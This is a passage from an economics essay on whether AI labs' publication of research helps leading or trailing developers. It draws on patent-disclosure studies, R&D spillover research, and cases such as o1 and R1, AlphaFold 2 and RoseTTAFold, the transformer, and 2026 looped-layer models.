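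Outsiders may also do useful work for free. When Alibaba releases its Qwen models, other developers adapt them to their own software, which saves Alibaba the effort. A company can also benefit when others adopt its standards. OpenAI and Google have adopted the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools that Anthropic donated to the Linux Foundation. Finally, a company may sell something that becomes more valuable when AI is cheap. Nvidia sells chips whichever lab has the best model, so it gains when good methods spread.

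Most of these returns come from releasing software, standards or finished models, so they are weaker evidence of what a lab gains by publishing research papers. They also aren't limited to leaders. A small lab that publishes good work may have more to gain in hiring, because fewer people have heard of it.

*Some like it free* (Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky, 2012) describes how disclosure can benefit the leader at the expense of competition. A firm that shares some of its technology may persuade a rival to wait and copy it instead of developing its own version in parallel. Publishing might therefore lengthen the leader's lead if rivals stop their own research, but not if they carry on as before.

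The argument relies on the fact that hurrying is expensive. Intel's 386 chip took 48 months and $200 million to develop, and finishing two weeks earlier would have added an estimated $8.6 million. In the version of the model that Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky present in their slides, completing a project of difficulty *Z* in time *T* costs

*rZ²/(e^(rT) − 1)*,

where *r* is the interest rate. If the rival waits until the leader has finished, the knowledge that the leader shares makes the rival's project easier by some fraction.

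The slides give illustrative values for two equally capable firms and an interest rate of 10 percent. Each firm earns 2 per period before either has the technology and 3 once both have it. While only the leader has it, the leader earns 4 and the rival earns 1.9. Solving the model with these values shows how sharing a little can pay:

| | Leader shares nothing, rival works in parallel | Leader shares 6 percent, rival waits |
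|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes in period | 11.1 | 12.0 |
| Rival finishes in period | 23.6 | 31.0 |
| Length of the lead | 12.5 periods | 19.1 periods |
| Leader's total profit, in present value | 21.2 | 21.7 |

If the leader shares 6 percent of the work, waiting becomes slightly more profitable for the rival than working in parallel. The leader then has the market to itself for longer and earns about 2 percent more. But if the leader shares more than about a quarter, the rival catches up so quickly that the leader would do better sharing nothing.

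Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky give Intel and AMD as a real example. While Intel shared its chip designs, AMD waited and copied them. When Intel stopped, AMD began developing its own chips in parallel. They believe this change hurt Intel's profits. This is one case, and other changes in the chip market could also have affected Intel. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, model a related strategy, where a leader announces a pending patent application to influence what a follower does in research and in the market.

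The strategy seems less likely to work in AI. A leading lab has several strong rivals and would need to persuade most of them to wait. In the model, a rival must choose between copying and doing its own research, but AI labs can do both, and MiniMax and Zhipu still spend most of their research compute on things other than final training runs. A detailed paper with code might also give away far more than a quarter of the work.

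A paper published after the leader finishes also comes too late to influence a rival's decision to wait, because the rival has to decide before then. A lab with a long record of publishing might still persuade rivals that its next method will be available soon. If it then stopped publishing, they would have more reason to search for the method themselves.

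## What studies of knowledge spillovers in other industries found

The arguments on both sides rely heavily on theoretical models and a few AI cases. Economists have far more data on other industries, much of it from patents. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for a public description of the invention. Later patents cite earlier ones, and these citations provide a rough record of who built on whose work. Few studies of these industries compare leaders with followers directly, but several divide firms into roughly similar groups.

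### How soon rivals find out anyway

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield knew of no systematic study of how quickly rivals learn about a firm's technology, so he collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

If the same were true in AI, a lab that published a method the day it was finished would typically save its rivals a year at most. But Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, and using it takes longer. An average also doesn't show whether strong competitors heard sooner than weak ones, though firms with many industry contacts presumably learn things earlier.

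*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long knowledge takes to appear in other firms' work, and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The difference would fit with publication speeding up diffusion, since firms publish their science in journals and often keep their technology to themselves for longer. But building on an invention may also take longer than building on a paper.

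### Knowledge gained and customers lost

A firm can learn a lot from a rival's research and still end up worse off if the rival uses that research to take the firm's customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated these two effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, using data on American firms over time.

They measured how close each pair of firms was in two respects: the technologies they worked on and the markets they sold in. A firm's exposure to other firms' research is then

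*w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …*,

where each *R* is another firm's research and each *w* is how close that firm is. Every firm has two such totals, one weighted by technology and one by market. If a firm does better when the first total rises, it is probably learning from others. If it does worse when the second rises, it is probably losing customers. The two totals can move separately because many firms are close in only one respect. A phone maker and a maker of car electronics, for instance, may work on similar chips for completely different customers.

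Spillovers are hard to measure partly because firms in a promising field tend both to spend more on research and to do well, even if they learn nothing from each other. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which affect a firm's research spending for reasons largely unrelated to how promising its field is.

They found that the knowledge effect was much larger than the loss of customers. The return to society from a firm's research was at least twice the return to the firm itself. Suppose, for example, that a firm's research earns it $20 million a year, including $5 million taken from a competitor, and that other firms gain $25 million by learning from it. The private return is $20 million. The social return is $40 million, because it excludes the $5 million that only moved from one firm to another and includes the $25 million that other firms gained.

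In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) extended the data to 2015 and found that spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, though the gap between social and private returns seemed to have widened somewhat.

Competing AI labs are close in both respects, since they train similar models and sell them to many of the same customers. An average across American industry may therefore overstate how much an AI lab benefits from a rival's research. A trailing lab loses customers to a better model whether or not the leader publishes, and the leader's paper can make up for only part of that loss. A developer that uses similar methods but sells in another country or to a specialized market can learn just as much from the leader and has fewer customers to lose to it.

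Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research produced lower social returns, because these firms tend to work in technological niches where few others can use what they discover. This may imply that small firms also learn less from others, since few other firms work on similar technology. But small AI labs often don't work in a niche. MiniMax and Zhipu train the same general kind of model as OpenAI, so this reason for small firms to gain less probably doesn't apply to them.

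### Earlier publication of American patents

These estimates cover everything firms learn from each other's research, by whatever route. Isolating the effect of publication requires something that changes what firms disclose without changing what they know, and an American law of 1999 came close. Before the law, patent applications stayed secret until the Patent Office granted them, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The American Inventor's Protection Act made most applications filed from November 29, 2000, public after 18 months. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that this brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. (An earlier version of their paper put it at two years.)

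The study compared 316,563 American patent applications with European applications for the same inventions. The European office had published applications after 18 months since 1977, so its practice didn't change. After the American law took effect, American patents received 5.7 percent more citations over five years than their European counterparts, and 14.7 percent more over ten. They also took 25 to 29 percent less time to reach a given number of citations. Firms' citations to their own earlier patents, which shouldn't depend on publication, showed no consistent change.

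The law also seems to have reduced duplicate work. Hegde and colleagues found that the similarity between patents and later ones rose by 12 percent at the median but fell by 2.1 percent at the 95th percentile, among the closest matches. Inventors apparently borrowed more from related work and filed fewer near copies. Leaders and followers can both save money this way, because a leader also wastes effort when it repeats a smaller firm's work.

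The gains were largest where knowledge spread least easily by other means. Publication in the United States cut the time to a first citation by 20 percent for inventions with a European version, even though anyone could already read that version, usually in English. The cut was 37 percent for inventions whose earlier publication was in Japanese. Patents by foreign inventors also gained more citations than those by Americans, possibly because Americans' ideas were already circulating at local meetings and conferences.

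This gives some support to the view that disclosure helps trailing developers. A researcher in San Francisco with friends at frontier labs may hear about a new method months before the paper appears, while a developer without those contacts may depend on the paper. But Hegde and colleagues did not sort the firms that used the patents into leaders and followers, so their main estimates do not show which group gained more.

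Kim and Valentine (2021) studied the same law in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, but addressed the question more directly by distinguishing between what a firm could learn from its rivals and what it had to reveal to them. Innovation increased at firms whose rivals revealed more and decreased at firms whose own inventions became visible to competitors.

A leader usually has more to reveal and less to learn than a follower. If the same pattern holds in AI, a rule that made every lab publish would tend to help trailing developers and hurt leaders. But Kim and Valentine grouped firms by how much information flowed in each direction, not by who was ahead. A trailing firm with many unpublished applications could have lost from the law, and a leader with very secretive rivals could have gained. Many firms must have learned from rivals' applications while rivals learned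 from theirs.

### Do small and young firms gain more?

Opponents of the 1999 law expected it to hurt small inventors. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate that early publication would harm inventors and stifle new inventions. Partly because of such concerns, Congress let applicants keep their applications secret until a patent was granted if they gave up patent protection abroad. About 9 percent did so, and as many as 25 percent in some fields, such as electric circuits.

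The opponents worried about small firms that disclose their work, but small firms seem to do relatively well as readers of what others disclose. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) studied the opening of patent libraries across the United States between 1975 and 1997. Before the internet, these libraries were the only places outside the Patent Office's headquarters where the public could search the full text of patents. Geoffrey Ball, who developed hearing aids, wrote that the library in Sunnyvale, California, was the only place he could research patents.

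Furman and colleagues compared patenting within 15 miles of each new patent library with patenting around similar libraries that held other government documents. Patenting rose by 18 percent in their preferred estimate, and by 8 to 20 percent across a range of comparisons. The effect was much weaker farther away, as one would expect if inventors had to travel to read the patents. It was strongest in chemistry, where patents tend to contain specific and useful information.

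They then made a stricter comparison, using areas that did not yet have a patent library but later got one. The table shows the increase in yearly patents per 100,000 residents, with the percentage increase in parentheses. "Young" firms had filed their first patent no more than three years before the library opened, and "large" firms had more than 20 patents by then.

| Type of firm | Compared with areas around other libraries | Compared with areas still waiting for a patent library |
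|---|---|---|
| Young | +1.4 (23%) | +1.6 (100%) |
| Old | +1.8 (16%) | +0.6 (4%) |
| Small | +1.7 (18%) | +1.6 (22%) |
| Large | +1.5 (18%) | +0.6 (7%) |

In the first comparison, small and large firms gained about equally. Young firms gained more in percentage terms but less in number of patents. In the second, young and small firms gained more on both measures, and only their increases were statistically significant. The 100 percent figure for young firms partly reflects how few patents they had to begin with. Furman and colleagues conclude only that young and small firms may have responded particularly strongly. They were more confident about young firms in an earlier version of the study, which the Cato Institute published in summary.

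Large firms may have gained less because many already had their own technical libraries, with patents and journals for their research staff. A new public library therefore mainly helped those without such access. Any developer can download an AI paper in seconds, but putting it to use is still difficult, and a large lab's absorptive capacity gives it an advantage there.

Small firms also suffered more when the government imposed secrecy. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the Second World War, when the Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, including applications for radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945.

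Gross compared secret patents with each other because the orders covered unusually important inventions, which would have made a simple comparison with other patents misleading. An order added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent filed in 1940 or 1941, but almost nothing for one filed in 1945. Patents that stayed secret for longer later received fewer citations. In an early version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940, according to *Fact of the Week* (2019) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank.

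Firms that received secrecy orders on a large share of their patent applications became less likely to patent in the same technology after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among firms with fewer than 20 patents before 1940 and firms without government research contracts. Gross suggests that secrecy may benefit established firms if it protects them from competing inventions.

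Secrecy orders harmed these small firms mainly by stopping them from patenting and often from selling their own inventions, rather than by keeping them from reading other firms' patents. Gross searched the catalogs of Du Pont, a chemical company, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that the government never considered for secrecy appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946. An AI lab that decides not to publish a method can still use it in its products, so it avoids most of this harm. The case is therefore limited evidence that openness helps weaker firms.

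### Whether sharing leaves less to share

Even if publication helps followers today, it may give leaders less reason to do the research that followers learn from. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, examined this by looking at which companies' patents cited 800,000 scientific papers published by American companies from 1980 to 2015. They took citations in a company's own patents as a sign that it was benefiting from its research, and citations in a rival's patents as a sign that the rival was also benefiting.

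Companies produced more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, rivals' patents were about as likely as a company's own patents to cite its papers in 1990, and twice as likely by 2015. Over the same period, companies devoted a shrinking share of their research and development spending to research.

An example with invented numbers shows what this could mean for followers. Suppose a norm requires a leading lab to publish whatever it discovers. A project costs the lab $10 million and earns it $14 million by improving its products, but rivals who read the paper take $3 million of its business. The lab still makes $1 million, so it goes ahead and its rivals learn something. If rivals became better at using papers and took $5 million instead, the lab would lose $1million, so it would drop the project and followers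 would learn nothing from it.

Without the norm, the lab would do the research, keep it secret and make $4 million. Arora and colleagues cannot easily distinguish this response from the first, because they measure research by counting publications. A company that stopped publishing but kept its laboratories open could look much like one that had closed them. Google's decision in 2023 to delay papers until it could use the results is closer to the second response. Followers lose the paper either way, but if the lab continues its research in secret, they may still learn something when it releases a product or an employee leaves.

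Evidence from the 1999 patent law points in the other direction. Hegde and colleagues found that firms whose inventions the law made public about 16 months sooner than average increased research spending by about 4 percent relative to other firms. The increase was largest in industries where technology changes fastest. These estimates cover only companies listed on American stock exchanges, and they combine two effects. A firm that patents in a field where approval used to be slow has to reveal its own inventions sooner, but it also sees its competitors' inventions sooner. Average research spending can therefore rise even if the firms that reveal the most reduce theirs, as Kim and Valentine's results suggest some did.

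Legal protection may explain much of the difference between the two findings. Once a patent was granted, the 1999 law let the inventor claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention between publication and grant, as long as the final patent covered substantially the same thing. A scientific paper gives its author no such right. AI papers are more like scientific papers in this respect, so the study of corporate science is probably the better guide to how labs would respond to a rule requiring them to publish.

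Bessen and Nuvolari examined historical cases in which a new technology existed alongside an older alternative for a decade or more. During this period, some inventors shared their knowledge with competitors without legal protection and still made a profit. This is possible when the new technology competes mainly with the old one, because a rival's improvement then takes customers from the old technology before it takes them from the inventor. A lab that sells AI to companies that would otherwise hire people may be in a similar position, but probably not if its customers can easily switch to another lab's model.

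Companies may have reduced their research for reasons other than spillovers to rivals. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that inventions from universities and public institutes replace some of the research that companies would have done themselves. It also found that companies respond little, if at all, to advances in abstract knowledge alone, but that scientists trained at universities increase corporate innovation. This is evidence against the idea that trailing developers can catch up by reading, since the most useful thing universities supply seems to be people who can do the work.

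### How AI papers differ from patents

People who read a patent can learn from it, but to use the invention they must pay for a license, wait for the patent to expire or find a way around it. A developer that reads about a new training method in a paper can usually copy it. Even if the lab had patented the method, it would struggle to prove that competitors were using it inside their own data centers. Readers can therefore gain more from an AI paper than from a patent, and the lab that publishes the paper has less protection.

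Inventors who publish patent applications may also get more in return than AI labs that publish research. Hegde and colleagues cite earlier work finding that inventors became about 30 percentage points more likely to license a patent before its approval once the law made applications public sooner. Kadowaki and Nagaoka (2024) point out in *Early Disclosure and Patent Value* that early publication also helps inventors establish that they were first, which strengthens their claims against competitors. An AI lab that publishes first gets credit from other researchers, and perhaps some good job applicants, but no claim on its rivals' revenue.

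Patents also convey information less well than papers do. Furman and colleagues note that lawyers often draft patents so that competitors can learn little from them, and that some inventors avoid reading them because knowingly infringing a patent increases their legal risk. AI researchers have no such reason to avoid papers. Studies of patents may therefore underestimate how much knowledge a good AI paper spreads.

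The time scales also differ greatly. The 1999 law cut a wait of more than three years to 18 months. Other labs had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, so if an AI lab waited 18 months to publish a method, its closest rivals might have little left to learn from it. After 18 months, the fast actor in the earlier example of Commey's formula (*λ* = 2) has a 95 percent chance of having the method, and the slow one (*λ* = 0.5) has a 53 percent chance. A long delay would therefore remove most of the benefit to close rivals but leave much of the benefit to distant ones, if they can use the method and it isn't obsolete.

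A small firm that read a patent in a public library could often test the idea with a few engineers and a workshop, but testing a method for training very large models may take thousands of chips. Young and small firms are therefore likely to gain less of an advantage from published research in AI than they did from patent libraries, at least for methods that work only at large scale.

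## When a lab shows that a direction works

When a lab shows that an approach works, as OpenAI did with o1, other labs may realize they can do it too and move staff and compute to the problem. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and other runners broke soon afterwards.

If learning that a direction works helps rivals a lot, a lab that keeps its methods secret still gives away much of their value whenever it releases a product. How much depends on what was holding its rivals back.

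### How a success changes a rival's plans

A lab considering an unproven approach doesn't know whether it works at all. Let *p* be the lab's estimate of the probability that it does. If it does work, let *h* be the chance that a month of research finds the right method. Another month is worth paying for if

*phV > c*,

where *V* is the value of having the method and *c* is the cost of the month.

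Suppose, with invented numbers, that the method is worth $300 million, a month of searching costs $6 million and *h* is 10 percent. The lab should then search only while *p* is above 20 percent. A lab that starts with *p* at 10 percent never searches, while a lab that starts at 30 percent gives up after six failed months, because each failure lowers *p*. Even if the approach works, the second lab has a 53 percent chance of quitting before it finds the method.

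When a competitor succeeds, *p* rises to nearly 100 percent. Both labs then search until they find the method, which takes ten months and costs $60 million on average. A published method helps more because the labs can rebuild it instead of searching for it. The table assumes that the approach works and that rebuilding takes two months for a well-equipped lab and twelve for a poorly equipped one.

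| Developer (all numbers invented) | Gain from learning that it works | Gain from the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Well equipped, doubtful (*p* = 10%, *h* = 10%) | $240 million | $288 million |
| Well equipped, already convinced (*p* = 90%, *h* = 10%) | $6 million | $54 million |
| Poorly equipped (*h* = 1%) | nothing | $228 million |

Knowing that the approach works is worth five sixths as much as having the method itself to a capable lab that had dismissed the approach. A lab that already believed in it gains little, because it would probably have kept searching. The poorly equipped developer gains nothing, because its chance of finding the method is too small to justify the search even when it knows that a working method exists.

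The example doesn't account for a method losing value once a competitor has it. But it suggests that learning only that a direction works mainly helps capable labs that had doubted it, while weak developers need the method itself.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. It correctly answered about 70 percent of the questions on the science test GPQA, on which GPT-4 had done barely better than guessing in mid-2023. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that OpenAI hid most of the reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Outsiders could see how well the approach worked without seeing the details of the method.

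Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek published the finished model, R1, in January 2025. Anthropic, a well-funded near rival, may therefore have been first to reproduce the approach, but DeepSeek, with far less compute, publicly showed a result before Google.

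These delays make catching up look faster than it was. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before it announced the model, so its rivals were further behind than the dates suggest.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), against 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Epoch calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate" and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o, with relatively little additional training. If so, nearly all of o1's total went into training GPT-4o, and the tenfold difference is little evidence of how much computation DeepSeek saved by knowing that reasoning models work. Neither figure includes failed experiments, where knowing that an approach works should save the most computation.

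DeepSeek disclosed much more than OpenAI had. It released R1's weights and a paper describing the training method and some failed attempts. Developers that couldn't run large-scale reinforcement learning could instead train on R1's outputs. About 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, were enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability to smaller models. Several Chinese labs then released open models of their own, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it abandoned its commitment to closed models.

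The o1 announcement seems to have helped labs that could already train large models, while R1 seems to have helped a much wider group. This fits the invented example, though the second group also had four more months to work on the problem.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a competition to predict the shapes of proteins, by a wide margin. DeepMind published its full method on July 15, 2021. The same day, an academic team published RoseTTAFold, a similar system it had built without seeing DeepMind's paper.

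The academics knew that the problem was solvable, and according to Epoch AI they also knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention to compare related protein sequences, predicted the structure with a single trained system, and handled rotations of the protein consistently. They didn't know the detailed architecture, the loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) or DeepMind's training techniques.

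RoseTTAFold came close to matching AlphaFold 2. On the CASP14 proteins, it scored about 80 percent on a measure of how well predicted shapes fit the real ones, and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train, about half as many as AlphaFold 2, but suspects that AlphaFold 2 still made better use of its compute.

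RoseTTAFold needed only 64 chips for four weeks. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took nearly 3,000 times as much computation. A university could therefore act on DeepMind's success in a way it couldn't with o1's.

The academics were also unusually well prepared. They had much less money than DeepMind, but they came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had finished second to DeepMind in the same competition. A laboratory new to the field would probably have needed much longer than seven months.

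### Google's transformer paper

Google disclosed far more in June 2017, when eight researchers published the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper described the full method, and Google released code for it. The largest version trained in three and a half days on eight chips, so almost any research group could test it.

OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the transformer, a year after Google's paper introduced the method. Google had known the method for longer than anyone and used it in its own models, so the paper alone can't explain why OpenAI had the leading chatbot. OpenAI had also spent years training larger and larger transformers, and it turned one into a product that people wanted to use, ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

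The case supports the view that a leader can lose its lead by publishing, but it is weaker evidence that publication favors small developers. Universities could read the same paper, but few could afford to train anything like GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, which would also make the architecture most valuable to a company that could pay for large training runs.

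More than five years passed between "Attention Is All You Need" and ChatGPT, compared with four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. This was partly because chips and datasets had to grow. But the paper also tested the transformer mainly on translation, and didn't show that it could power a chatbot with millions of users. ChatGPT showed this, though OpenAI released little technical detail about it. Google had known the method since 2017, but ChatGPT gave it a reason to hurry, and it opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public within four months.

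### Recurrent depth in 2026

An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called looping, passes each token through some of its layers more than once. This lets the model do more computation without more parameters. More of its reasoning may also be hidden, because a model that computes more internally may write out fewer steps.

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, would use the technique, according to a TechCrunch article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that the technique applied to only part of the model's architecture. OpenAI disputed The Information's reporting, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

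OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tried to correct fears about hidden reasoning by saying that the depth of computation in the company's best models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His remark also gave competitors a useful clue, since it implied that if OpenAI was looping layers at all, it wasn't looping them very many times. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra uses looping, but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it and that Pachocki's remark would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

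On November 23, twelve weeks after The Information's report, Zhipu AI released GLM-5.4, which runs 28 of its layers twice, a technique called looping. *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says that Zhipu had earlier tested looping on a 30-billion-parameter model. In the company's own tests, looping added about 10 percent to the training compute and improved results in mathematics and science. According to Inc. Russia, Zhipu then kept the cost moderate by adapting an existing base model instead of training a new one.

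Zhipu is a trailing developer, with a small fraction of OpenAI's compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, closer rivals to OpenAI, had also discussed the technique, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish article that also relays The Information's reporting through TechCrunch. Either could use looping in a closed model without announcing it, so the first developer to act publicly wasn't necessarily the first overall.

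Zhipu may not have been responding to the reports about Astra, because much of the method was already public. Researchers described a looped design called the Universal Transformer in 2018. In 2025, Google researchers found that running *k* layers *L* times could perform nearly as well as an ordinary model with *k × L* layers on many reasoning tasks, as 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) recounts. In July 2026, the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B ran its 22 layers twice. Its developers reported that a third pass improved it too little to be worth adding, and Zhipu also settled on two passes.

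Unlike these papers, the reports about Astra could have been a sign that looping was worth using in a flagship model. Small tests of looping can be misleading. Raschka describes experiments with a looped design called Mixture-of-Recursions, in which the ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, 135 million parameters. In larger models, the looped version caught up and was often better. A developer that could run only the smallest test would have dropped the idea, so evidence that looping works at the frontier would be especially useful to that developer.

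But learning that a method works can't help a rival more than the method itself does, and looping may not help much. Raschka reports that in September 2026 researchers compared looped and ordinary models of up to 54 billion parameters and estimated that the looped ones needed 6.8 to 18 percent less training compute to reach the same prediction error. Raschka thinks better training methods and data explain most of Astra's success. If he is right, a rival that rushed to copy the looping would have copied one of the less important parts of Astra.

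Much smaller developers tried looping too. In October 2026, Digisensus, a firm in Vilnius, ran some of the middle layers of two open Qwen models several times without any retraining. Its *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* reports that dozens of settings brought no improvement beyond chance. The firm was following a paper that found a gain of 2.6 percentage points on a model with 4 billion parameters, but at most 1.1 points on one with 30 billion.

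In December, the developer Jason Titus reported in *Qwen 4 Is Looped!* (2026) that looping 16 layers of an open 35-billion-parameter model, with a small add-on, raised its score on a coding test from 48.3 to 66.7 percent. Nobody appears to have checked this independently. He also reports a gain of 6.7 points on a mathematics exam, but the exam has only 30 questions, so that amounts to two more correct answers. If the coding result holds up, one person with very little compute can improve a model by looping its layers. Digisensus' failure suggests that doing this takes more than knowing the general idea.

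### Other explanations for the timing

When one lab announces a success and another soon matches it, the second may have learned from the first or may already have been working on the same idea. These explanations are hard to tell apart because, in most such cases, the first lab to follow had relevant experience.

DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. The announcement may have persuaded DeepSeek to spend more on this work, but DeepSeek had already begun it. And if Anthropic really did reproduce reasoning models in two weeks, it must already have had most of the parts. A fast response is therefore weaker evidence than a slow one that a rival learned something from the announcement.

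Parallel work is even more plausible for looping. FaceMind, a Chinese start-up, published a paper on looped models in June 2026, before the reports about Astra, and its founder says he began exploring the idea around 2022. RoseTTAFold is better evidence that a demonstration matters, because its designers used what they knew of AlphaFold 2's outline to build their system, though they might have reached a similar design more slowly on their own.

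People also spread knowledge by changing jobs and talking to each other. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the transformer paper, joined OpenAI in 2021. OpenAI had already released GPT-3 by then, so his move can't explain its early progress with transformers. Gossip and hiring could have helped other labs in the San Francisco area learn about o1 before OpenAI announced it. Epoch AI suspects that being nearby mainly benefits labs with a lot of compute, since so many of them are there. Proximity is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's progress, since it is based in China.

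A rival could also have trained on the leader's outputs. OpenAI made this harder by hiding o1's reasoning traces, though rivals could still collect its final answers. Some analysts' comparisons of the words that different models overuse suggest that DeepSeek trained on text from OpenAI's models and later switched to Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence. It also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires a lab to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek may have saved some effort by using other models' outputs, but it would still have had to make the reinforcement learning work.

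Training on other models' outputs is an even less likely source of GLM-5.4's looping. It could have made GLM-5.4 better at answering questions, but a model's answers don't reveal how many times it runs its layers.

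## When a lab publishes what failed

Labs can use each other's published failures, as well as successes, to decide which research directions to pursue or drop. They have plenty of failures to share, since even the smaller labs use most of their research compute outside final training runs, and some of that must go to experiments that don't work. If labs published these results, they could in principle avoid repeating each other's failed experiments.

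### Ten approaches, one of which works

Suppose a problem has ten possible solutions, each equally likely to be the only one that works. Testing each takes a month. A small developer that tests one at a time would need 5.5 months on average. If a leader reports that six have failed, four remain, and the average falls to 2.5 months.

A larger developer that tests five approaches at once has an even chance of succeeding in the first month and otherwise succeeds in the second. With the report, it can test all four remaining approaches in one month.

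| | Small developer (one test at a time) | Larger developer (five at once) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time without the report | 5.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Expected time with the report | 2.5 months | 1 month |
| Time saved | 3 months | half a month |
| Tests saved, on average | 3 | 3.5 |

The small developer saves six times as much time, but the larger one saves slightly more compute, because each month of its work uses five times as much.

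The example assumes that neither developer has started. A close rival may already have found many of the same dead ends. If the larger developer had ruled out four of the six itself, the report would save it only about five days.

Published failures can also be wrong. Suppose a bug spoiled one of the leader's tests, and the approach that works is among the six reported failures. The small developer spends four months on the other four approaches and then retests the six, which takes another 3.5 months on average. It needs 7.5 months in total, two more than if it had never seen the report. The larger developer can use its spare fifth slot to retest one of the six in the first month, so it loses only about ten days.

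A report of failed approaches can help readers who aren't certain it is right. If there is a 20 percent chance that the working approach is among the six reported failures, the small developer still expects to finish in 3.5 months. Following the report saves time on average until that chance reaches 60 percent, when the list is no better than six approaches picked at random.

The bigger danger is that a misled developer runs out of money before it finds the solution. With a budget for five tests, the small developer has a 50 percent chance of finding it without a report, but a 17 percent chance if it follows the mistaken report.

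### Why silence can pay

Writing up a failed experiment takes time and earns researchers little credit. The lab may also be unsure whether the idea or its own code was at fault. A leading lab has a commercial reason not to publish as well, because in the example its report saves a small competitor three months.

Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, argue that firms hide their dead ends because they benefit when competitors waste effort on them. In their model, two firms start on a risky project that will yield either a large prize or nothing, and each can switch to a safe project with a smaller prize. Each firm can see its rival's successes, but not its rival's dead ends or which project its rival is working on. A firm that hits a dead end switches to the safe project, where it has a head start for as long as its rival keeps working on the risky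 one.

The rival can still learn something from the silence. If the risky project were good, the other firm would probably have announced a success by now. One firm is slower than the other, and after *t* months without news from either side, its confidence that the risky project is good has fallen to

*μ / (1 + (1 − μ)λt)*,

where *μ* is the initial probability and *λ* is the faster firm's monthly rate of discovery. In a 2013 working-paper version, Akcigit and Liu illustrate the model with figures based on the drug industry, including a *μ* of 17 percent and a *λ* of 6.5 percent. After 36 months of silence, the slower firm's confidence is down to about 6 percent and it gives up.

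Secrecy causes two kinds of waste. Firms continue with projects that a rival knows are hopeless, and the slower firm sometimes abandons a project that would have worked, because it can't tell whether the faster firm has ruled the project out or just hasn't found anything yet.

With these figures, the two firms together spend an average of 14.9 years on risky research for each successful drug if they hide their dead ends, and 11 years if they share them. Secrecy raises the cost per drug from $382 million to $499 million and destroys 12 to 13 percent of the value that the firms could create by cooperating. The loss is almost as large when the safe project is worth only $1 after costs, because any prize gives a firm a reason to hide its dead ends.

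Sharing cuts the slower firm's average time on a risky project from 16.1 months to 10.9, and the faster firm's from 13.8 to 10.9. The slower firm saves more time. But under the model's assumptions, a month of research costs the slower firm about $1.6 million and the faster one about $4.1 million, so the faster firm saves more money, about $12 million compared with about $8.5 million. The same reversal occurs in the example with ten approaches.

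The slower firm also has more to lose by revealing its own dead ends, because it then faces a stronger competitor on the safe project. Akcigit and Liu calculate the smallest payments the firms would have to make to each other for both to report dead ends immediately. If the safe project is worth $10 million after costs, the slower firm would need about $4.7 million for each report and the faster one about $1.8 million.

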